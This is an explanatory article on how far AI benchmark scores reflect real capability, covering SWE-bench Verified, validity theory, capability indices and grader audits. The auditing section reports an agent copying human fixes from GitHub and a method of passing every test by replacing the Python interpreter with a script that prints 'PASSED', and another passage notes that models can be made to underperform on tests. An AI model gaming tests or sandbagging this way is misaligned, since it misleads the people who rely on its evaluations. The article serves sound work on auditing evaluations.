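# How reliably AI benchmarks measure real-world capability, and how to score work that involves human judgement

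## What a benchmark score is and what it is used to claim

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, medical exam questions, software bugs to fix or commissioned design work. A developer runs a model on all of them and reports one number, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Readers take that number as a measure of what the model can do outside the test. That inference needs separate evidence, even when the developer has computed the number carefully.

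Several groups rely on benchmark scores. Companies choosing a product read them on launch pages, near promises such as "Professional outputs that match industry standards", a heading in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Developers use scores in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists a programming benchmark among the tests the company used to judge how much risk a model posed by acting on its own. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, and governments use both the scores and the forecasts to plan for changes in employment. Errors affect these groups differently. A buyer loses money when a score is too high, but for a safety team a score that is too low is worse, because a dangerous capability then goes unnoticed.

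### The parts of a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in OpenAI's safety tests, consists of 500 tasks, each based on a real fix to one of twelve open-source Python programs. The tasks come from an older set that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a program's maintainers accept or reject. Jimenez and colleagues kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and came with tests, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI then hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of these for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and selected the 500 from those that passed.

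One task concerns SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that its kernS function crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent, an AI model that works through a task by using tools over many steps, receives this report and a copy of the code from before the repair. It is not given the human repair or the tests. Codebases in the original set average 438,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the few lines at fault. The agent edits those lines and submits a patch, a file that lists the changes.

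A grader decides whether an output passes, and can be a program, a person or another AI model. In SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a program that applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it. For the SymPy task, such a test calls kernS on the expression from the report and checks that it returns the correct algebra. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair and must still pass, so a patch fails if it fixes the reported fault but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 tests of this second kind per task in the original set.

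A patch resolves its task only if it passes every test in both groups. The score is the share of tasks resolved, so an agent that resolves 400 of the 500 scores 80%. When the original benchmark appeared in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of its tasks.

The remaining part is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* describes the simple loop that the research group uses in its own runs. The model takes one action, receives the output and a reminder of how much of its budget remains, and acts again. It has a command line and two tools for editing files. It may use up to 2 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), not counting text it has already processed. Epoch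 AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history, since the model could otherwise look up the human solution. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines.

Such choices can change a score substantially. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. The effect persists with much stronger models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, on a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting scored 62.7% in a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together. To account for this, the maintainers of SWE-bench offer a full leaderboard for whole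 systems of any design and a restricted one on which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold.

### Validity and reliability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a capability such as mathematical reasoning can't be measured directly, as a person's height can. A benchmark instead measures something observable that stands in for the capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks this substitution into steps, using the older benchmark GSM8K as an example. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school maths word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. A claim about reasoning depends on every step. The problems might need little reasoning, for instance, or the exact match might reject a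 correct answer in an unexpected format.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified might be good evidence that an agent can fix small bugs in Python programs but very poor evidence that it can design a payment system. Reliability is how consistent a score is across different runs, tasks or graders.

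A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system writes safe summaries of patient records, and passes every summary that is under 150 words and states the patient's age. Any two graders will agree on the result, and scores will be similar from week to week, but a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can still pass. Unreliability is easier to notice because the score changes between runs. If it shifts by ten points, it cannot support a claim based on a three-point difference.

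Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results outside the test. Establishing it requires collecting those results, for example by checking whether agents with higher scores went on to fix more of the faults in a company's own software. The choice of tasks can weaken the forecast. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a weak guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

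### Four claims that people rest on a score

The claim that model A is better than model B needs the least evidence. Both models face the same tasks and the same grader, so a grader that is too lenient may still rank them correctly if it is lenient to both. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an example from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. Human judges accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's work and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while an automated judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. The automated judge's rates were more than double the human judges' rates, but its ranking of the models the Center tested largely agreed with the human ranking.

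Even a ranking of models may be due to chance. Treating the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as a random sample gives a score of 80% a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points may be luck. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A claim that one model is better than another fails if the order reverses on repeated runs, or on another equally fair choice of tasks. The claim also needs to specify what the model is better at, because the order can change with the ability measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software part.

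"The agent can finish such tasks unaided" is a claim about a level of ability, so errors that cancel out in a ranking no longer cancel. A pass has to mean that the work is finished, and the tasks have to represent the kind of work claimed, which is usually narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain consider a near-perfect score strong evidence that models can fix small to medium problems in Python code, but they do not extend this to software engineering as a whole. Even the narrower claim would fail if experienced maintainers rejected many of the patches that pass, or if success dropped sharply on new faults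 of similar size in code absent from the model's training data. The second is a real possibility, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for the benchmark over flawed tests and contamination (the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data).

No score from running the agent alone can settle the claim that "a person works better with it", because the test leaves that person out. An agent that fails half its tasks may still save a programmer an hour by locating the right file, while one that completes nearly all of them may slow the programmer down if every patch has to be read closely to find the bad ones. Testing the claim requires comparing the results of similar people doing similar work with and without the system. The change in results that the system causes is called uplift.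 If those without the system do equally good work in the same time, the claim is false for that work and those people.

The claim that "the job can be handed over" needs the most evidence, because a job also includes deciding which tasks to do, gathering what they require and answering for the result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks of paid professional work and finds the tasks well defined and largely self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect that if systems score highly, people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, but they do not think such scores would show that a whole profession can be automated. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) rates the newest models as often expert, but likewise notes that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many. Direct evidence would be a period in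 which the system does the work in its usual setting, nobody corrects the output without recording it, and the employer counts the failures and what they cost. The claim fails if people still have to check every result and the checking takes as long as the work did, or if one rare mistake costs more than all the savings.

### Work in which a person takes part

Much of AI use today falls between an agent working alone and a person working alone. In a human-in-the-loop process, a person instructs, corrects, approves or completes an AI system's work. For example, a marketing manager might ask an agent for a brochure about a medical device. After reading the draft, she realizes it should address hospitals, not patients, and asks for a new version. She then rewrites the opening herself and approves the rest.

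A fixed answer key does not suit this work. A good second draft depends on the manager's comments on the first, and a different first draft would have led to different comments, so nobody can write out the correct outputs in advance. The finished brochure also includes her work, so its quality is not all due to the agent. An answer key also does not measure the hour she spent, which may be the main thing her employer wants to know.

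The usual benchmarks avoid the problem by leaving such work out. All three that Brand and Burnham examined give the agent a single prompt and grade a single set of outputs, with none of the back-and-forth in which people work out goals and give feedback. For SWE-bench Verified, developers screening the tasks flagged 38.3% of the descriptions as underspecified, and OpenAI removed those with serious gaps. That was the right decision for a test with a fixed answer key, because it is unfair to fail an agent for not guessing what a description left out. In a company, though, vague reports are common, and the programmer asks the person who wrote the report what they meant.

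### High scores and ordinary work

By late 2026, AI models had near-perfect scores on some difficult benchmarks but still often fell short of professionals on paid work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of projects on which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Despite this very fast rise, the best agent still did worse than the professional on more than half of the projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra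 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons for a gap of this kind. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do, without reference to human performance. They also tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train their models toward the test. Only this last reason casts doubt on the scores. The other two concern which tasks get into a benchmark, and they would leave a gap even if no developer trained toward the test. GPT-6 Astra's 98% can be accurate for hard mathematics problems with checkable answers and still be weak evidence that the model can animate an advertisement to a client's brief.

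## Checking whether a test supports the claim made from it

The first step is to write the claim in one sentence, before anyone looks at a score. Suppose an accounting firm wants to use an agent on its small clients' books. "The agent is good at finance" is too vague to test, so the firm needs a claim specific enough to turn out false, such as "The agent can match a small shop's monthly bank statement to its ledger and flag every entry it cannot explain."

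Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, then ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which is something directly observable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or a construct, which is an abstract ability such as mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the test recorded, the more evidence it needs. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They think it is reasonable to infer that the system can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but much less reasonable to infer that it reasons like a human expert. Even the smaller inference is weaker than they suggest, because olympiad problems require only school mathematics, but anyone can easily check it by running the system on the textbook questions.

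The accounting firm's claim is close to a criterion, but the firm still has to define the ability. It includes matching payments to invoices, spotting duplicates and noticing missing receipts, but not tax advice. With that definition, the firm can choose tasks that represent the work. It could list every client's monthly accounts from the past two years and draw 200 at random, with extra draws from the messiest clients so that rare but expensive problems appear. It must then give the extra files less weight in the average, or the score will understate how well the agent does in a typical month. An agent that passes on the tidiest files may fail on loose paper receipts, so the firm should not test only on tidy files just because they are already in a spreadsheet.

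Next the firm looks for evidence beyond the score. It can have accountants rate several agents' work on other files, without knowing the scores, and check whether the ratings agree with the scores. It can also run the agents on the current month's books and count the errors that accountants find later. The firm should decide beforehand what result would refute the claim, for example more than one missed entry in a hundred. If the agent fails only on clients who trade in foreign currencies, the firm can keep the test and narrow the claim to its other clients. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that olympiad problems can support modest claims even if they are a poor measure of reasoning.

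### Kinds of validity

Researchers in psychology and education distinguish several kinds of evidence that can support a claim. One is content validity, which means that the tasks cover the ability in question. Researchers can disagree about which tasks to choose. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark by sampling sectors according to their share of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to come first from the few fields where the strongest models pay off most. Their own benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits a claim about where the newest models will earn money, but an insurer would learn little from it about its own work.

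Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. If two teams independently write benchmarks for this skill, the models that do well on one should do well on the other. If they don't, at least one benchmark measures something else.

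Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that a score should not reflect abilities outside the claim. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model may reason correctly and still lose the point for a misplaced bracket, so the reasoning score partly measures formatting. One way to check is to ask trivially easy questions that require the same format. If models that fail the easy version also do badly on the hard one, the format may be the cause.

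Freiesleben illustrates predictive validity with a company that picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its high reasoning score. The company would need to check that models with higher reasoning scores fill in more forms correctly.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and that models in this category face heavier obligations. A developer who wants to avoid those obligations would benefit from a low score, and the paper cites research showing that people can program models to underperform on tests. A benchmark that measures capability well might therefore stop doing so once a law relies on it.

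### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers collect such evidence. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these and kept 522, from which 29 experts selected 445 by hand. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering its definition of the ability, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. Two people separately reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

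Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% relied at least partly on artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. In 12.3% of cases, all the tasks came from data that happened to be at hand, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 53.4% of papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About a third (35.2%) compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its figures may not apply to the tests on launch pages.

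From these results Bean and colleagues derived eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. They tried them out on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Clear definition, but one score mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Arithmetic slips can cost points; accepting an expression and computing it during grading would prevent this |
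| Construct a representative dataset | Varied problems, checked by people, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | No reused data |
| Prepare for contamination | No problems held back; models do markedly worse on new ones of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, repeated runs, standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis in the original paper |
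| Justify the benchmark's validity | Comparison with earlier problem sets, but no account of how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths, but they question whether performance on its maths problems is evidence of logical reasoning.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no test set can measure general ability. Every dataset is a finite collection that particular people assembled from particular sources, and a high score shows success on that collection. Adding tasks makes the collection larger, but someone still has to explain why success on it should carry over to everything outside it. The paper became the starting point for Eriksson and colleagues' survey of about 110 critical publications.

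### What a reasoning benchmark would have to show

Psychologists disagree about what such an explanation requires. Freiesleben compares three accounts and uses reasoning as the test case.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to observable results. On their account, the makers of a reasoning benchmark would first write down the relations they expect. Freiesleben takes these from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. Reasoning includes tasks such as logical deduction, sequence continuation and planning, and it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The makers would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, test many models on reasoning and the other abilities, and compare the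 correlations with their predictions. A model with excellent reasoning and very poor working memory would not fit those predictions. Either the test or the theory could be wrong, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first because benchmark design is still immature.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, treat validity as an argument that links the answers on a test to the use of the score. For a reasoning benchmark, the argument might be that the grader marks answers correctly, that other problems of the same kind would give a similar score, that success on these problems carries over to, say, legal analysis, and that a law firm that chooses a model by this score will be better off. Each step needs its own evidence, and the argument is only as good as its weakest step. Critics object that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone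 establishes it. Freiesleben adds that the account gives little help in working out what reasoning is.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the most demanding. The ability a test is meant to measure must exist, and differences in that ability must cause the differences in scores. Borsboom wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Scores on two reasoning tests would correlate closely if some models had memorised the answers to both. For an AI model, causal evidence would probably have to come from inside the network. Researchers would need to find the mechanism that does the reasoning, weaken it, and see the reasoning score fall while scores for factual recall stay the same. No current reasoning benchmark meets this standard, because researchers have so far found mechanisms mostly for narrow behaviour such as adding numbers.

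Freiesleben prefers the network of correlations because it gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring proof that the ability exists inside the model. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns argues that theories of human ability can't be applied to models unchanged, because models, unlike people, can memorise test sets from training data and improve predictably with size. Freiesleben treats the network from human psychology as a starting point and accepts that the one for AI may end up different.

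The choice of theory matters most for broad claims. The accounting firm can follow Kane and check each step in the inference from its test results to work on its clients' books, without deciding whether the agent reasons. A developer who claims that a model "reasons at expert level" can't avoid that question, and should at least be able to state which results would count against the claim.

### The evidence for a general ability

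Critics of benchmarks also have to explain why different benchmarks rank models so similarly. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks, using the models that had taken both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A maths score is therefore almost as informative about coding as about other maths tests, whereas it would be nearly useless for predicting a coding score if each benchmark measured only skill at its own puzzles.

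Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of mixed ages. Epoch AI itself warns of this, and adds that the correlations rest on relatively few observations. The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is also poor evidence of discriminant validity, since it suggests that "maths" and "coding" tests largely measure the same thing.

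The Epoch Capabilities Index puts this common element on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, and the current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It borrows from item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

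score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise from there. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

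A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. Models scored on both an old test and a new one link the two, so a 2023 model can be compared with a 2026 model even if they share no benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues checked whether the combined scale predicts a different kind of result, using data on time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. They fitted the relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the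 median R² was 0.62, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average.

Other combined measures give similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 AI model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, found that the direction of its results stayed the same when it replaced the index with either of two other scales.

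This is good evidence that benchmarks measure something real in common and that an index can separate generations of models. An index is less useful for choosing between close competitors. In Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed.

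A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* looks for these differences by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculating a model's capability from its results in one field. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the pace of the leading models since late 2024. Differences can also appear within one kind of work. In tests of long office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's but its presentation was worse.

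The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence without adding any new information. An index built mostly from maths and reasoning tests will favour models that are good at those skills.

### Ability or model size

The shared element might also be something other than an ability. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Earlier studies of AI models found one dominant factor, and one study interpreted it as "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected it mostly reflected model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything.

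Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that an AI model's size influences several hidden abilities, which in turn influence its test scores, and it allows for measurement error. It also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, as the Epoch index does, whereas the usual factor analysis assumes a straight line. Kearns fitted both versions to the results of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 sets of language and logic puzzles.

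The usual analysis produced a single factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common and rose with model size. The structured model produced three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was associated with simple counting and parsing, the second with logical steps and intuitions about meaning, such as recognising sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of many changes in sequence. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size. But in the thesis's own results, a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size also produced three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the general factor. Adding size mainly gave a better balance between fit and simplicity.

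Size explains only part of the correlation between the puzzle sets, which averaged 0.64 and was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Kearns also held back each set in turn, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest scores on the missing one. These predictions had smaller errors than predictions from size alone on all 19 sets. Their average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an established method that also extracts abilities from scores, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A model's results on several tests thus help predict its result on another, but it is still unsettled how many abilities those results reflect.

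### Why economic effects lag behind scores

All of these forecasts predict other test results. A harder test of predictive validity is whether rising scores bring matching changes in the economy. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. National productivity statistics have shown no comparable acceleration.

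The two are hard to compare. Epoch AI notes that equal steps on its index need not correspond to equal steps in anything else people care about. When the index launched, a five-point gain coincided with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, but nobody has a similar conversion into output per worker, so the lag doesn't prove the scores wrong. The lag has three main explanations, which have different implications for benchmarks.

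One possible reason for the gap is that benchmark tasks are unrepresentative. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically valuable work. If this is the main reason, models should fail at ordinary work even for employers eager to use them. Hong found some evidence of this, as the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. But results on realistic work are also rising fast, including on the Remote Labor Index, so unrepresentative tasks may explain a delay better than a permanent gap.

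Another explanation is that developers train their models towards the tests. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate its index, and sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do it more aggressively. If developers are training towards the tests, scores should drop on new tasks of the same kind, as they did for GSM8K. This is probably only part of the explanation, because scores that came mainly from training for particular tests would not predict time horizons so well.

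The third explanation is slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David described how American factories had electric motors for decades before their productivity rose sharply, because the large gains came only when owners rebuilt their plants around the new machines. Firms may likewise need years to reorganise their work around AI, and until then even a perfectly accurate test would show gains that the economy does not. Customers do seem to notice capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that demand for a model rises with its capability score, on either of the two measures it compares. But customers also read published scores, so demand may partly reflect the scores themselves, and choosing the best model is much easier than reorganising a company. Slow adoption is the hardest explanation to refute, since its defenders can blame any shortfall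 on firms that have not adapted yet. They would have a stronger case if they said in advance how large a gain they expect and by what date.

All three explanations can be true at once. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the tasks in a bookkeeping benchmark, 75% of newly written tasks of the same kind, and 40% of a random sample of real accounts. If one accounting firm in ten uses it, and only for this work, it successfully handles about 4% of the bookkeeping in the sector. The fall from 90% to 75% is due to training towards the test, the fall from 75% to 40% to unrepresentative tasks, and the fall from 40% to 4% to limited adoption. A firm can measure the first two falls within weeks by writing new tasks and sampling its own files. National statistics would take years to show an effect, and still would not separate the three causes.

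## Auditing the tasks and the automatic grader

The 90% and 75% figures in the bookkeeping example are only as accurate as the grader that produced them. A grader can accept bad work (a false pass), which raises the score, or reject good work (a false fail), which lowers it. When a benchmark has similar numbers of both, the average score can be about right even though the grader is wrong on many individual tasks, so an audit has to check the tasks one by one.

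In the easiest check, which requires no reading, the auditor submits the reference answer (the solution the benchmark's makers treat as correct) and then an empty one. The grader should accept the first and reject the second. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 642 tasks in the repaired programming benchmark meet both conditions. One discarded task had a test that could not run because the test machine lacked a program called SoftHSM. The grader counted the skipped test as a failure, so no solution could pass.

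### Reading a task with its tests

Many faults are mismatches between a task and its grader, so an auditor has to read both to find them. The auditor should list everything the tests require and mark each requirement as stated in the task, obvious from convention or the existing code, or left open. For each requirement left open, the auditor should try to describe a correct solution that would violate it.

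*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. A user reports that a date picker in Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the user's report never mentions. A programmer could reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the picker already does for other invalid dates, but that repair would fail the test.

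AI models can now do much of this reading. Aggarwal and Hu gave the task descriptions and tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a task as too strict only if both models did. On tasks that earlier evidence had sorted, the pair caught 89% of the too-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones. The pair's 4% rate may be higher on hard tasks, because at least 90% of the leading agents solve each sound task in this check. Also showing the models the human repair made little difference to their accuracy but led them to agree more often.

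### Inspecting failed and passed runs

Tasks that strong models keep failing are a good place to look for false fails. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses statistics to find questions that unusually many models fail, then has a language model explain what might be wrong with them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

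When several models agree on a multiple-choice answer that the key marks as wrong, that is a useful sign of an error in the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older test of general and professional knowledge. The key was wrong in 63 of the 69 disputed cases.

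The auditor then reads the rejected work. Dan and colleagues describe a task in which the instructions told the agent to fall back on a folder's name. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample" because the human repair removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions didn't mention.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 training tasks, checked suspected false fails by running code. For each suspect requirement, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the human repair in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. Two AI models both confirmed false fails on 963 tasks and disagreed about another 128. The method depends on the new patch being correct, so the models also reviewed each other's patches on disputed tasks.

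Passed runs get less attention because nobody complains about a pass. An auditor should read a fairly large random sample of them, because even if 60 passes include no false ones, the true share of false passes could still be as high as 5%. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Those tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. Experts can also reject a passing patch for reasons that no test covers.

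The record of an agent's actions can show that it passed a task without doing any problem-solving. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied human repairs word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. They also showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any of the program's code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". This worked because the grader ran on the machine the agent had just used. Their new version moves the agent's patch to a clean copy before testing it.

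Several experts should label each suspect task, since a single reader can mistake an unfamiliar convention for a fault. Each expert should judge the task before seeing the others' verdicts, and cite the line of the task or test that supports their view. They also need a shared definition of each kind of fault. Dan and colleagues count instructions that give away part of the solution as a fault, but Brand and Denain argue that real bug reports often suggest a fix and that removing the suggestions would make the test less realistic. The 23 engineers who reviewed the flags for Dan and colleagues rejected flags of this kind more often than any other.

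### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. A separate team checked every problem the engineers reported.

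OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks had no faults. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so the leading models would have had little room to improve.

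This estimate is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain gave in June 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems solved, judged 14 of the 40 invalid, and extrapolated to the rest. OpenAI used more reviewers per task, and any one of them could trigger a second check, so it was likely to find more. Both audits started from tasks that systems had failed, which makes them poor at finding false passes.

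Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges flagged the tests for 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as too strict. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. When a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches passed, which would raise a submission's score by up to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches are probably still wrong, because 29% of rejected patches also passed when Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

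### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new setting called edit_only that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, so its training data evidently included material published after the repair.

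Contamination therefore makes faulty tasks more misleading. A model that solves the problem from the description alone fails, while one that has memorized the human repair uses the expected name and passes. On such tasks, a difference between two models' scores may mostly reflect differences in their training data.

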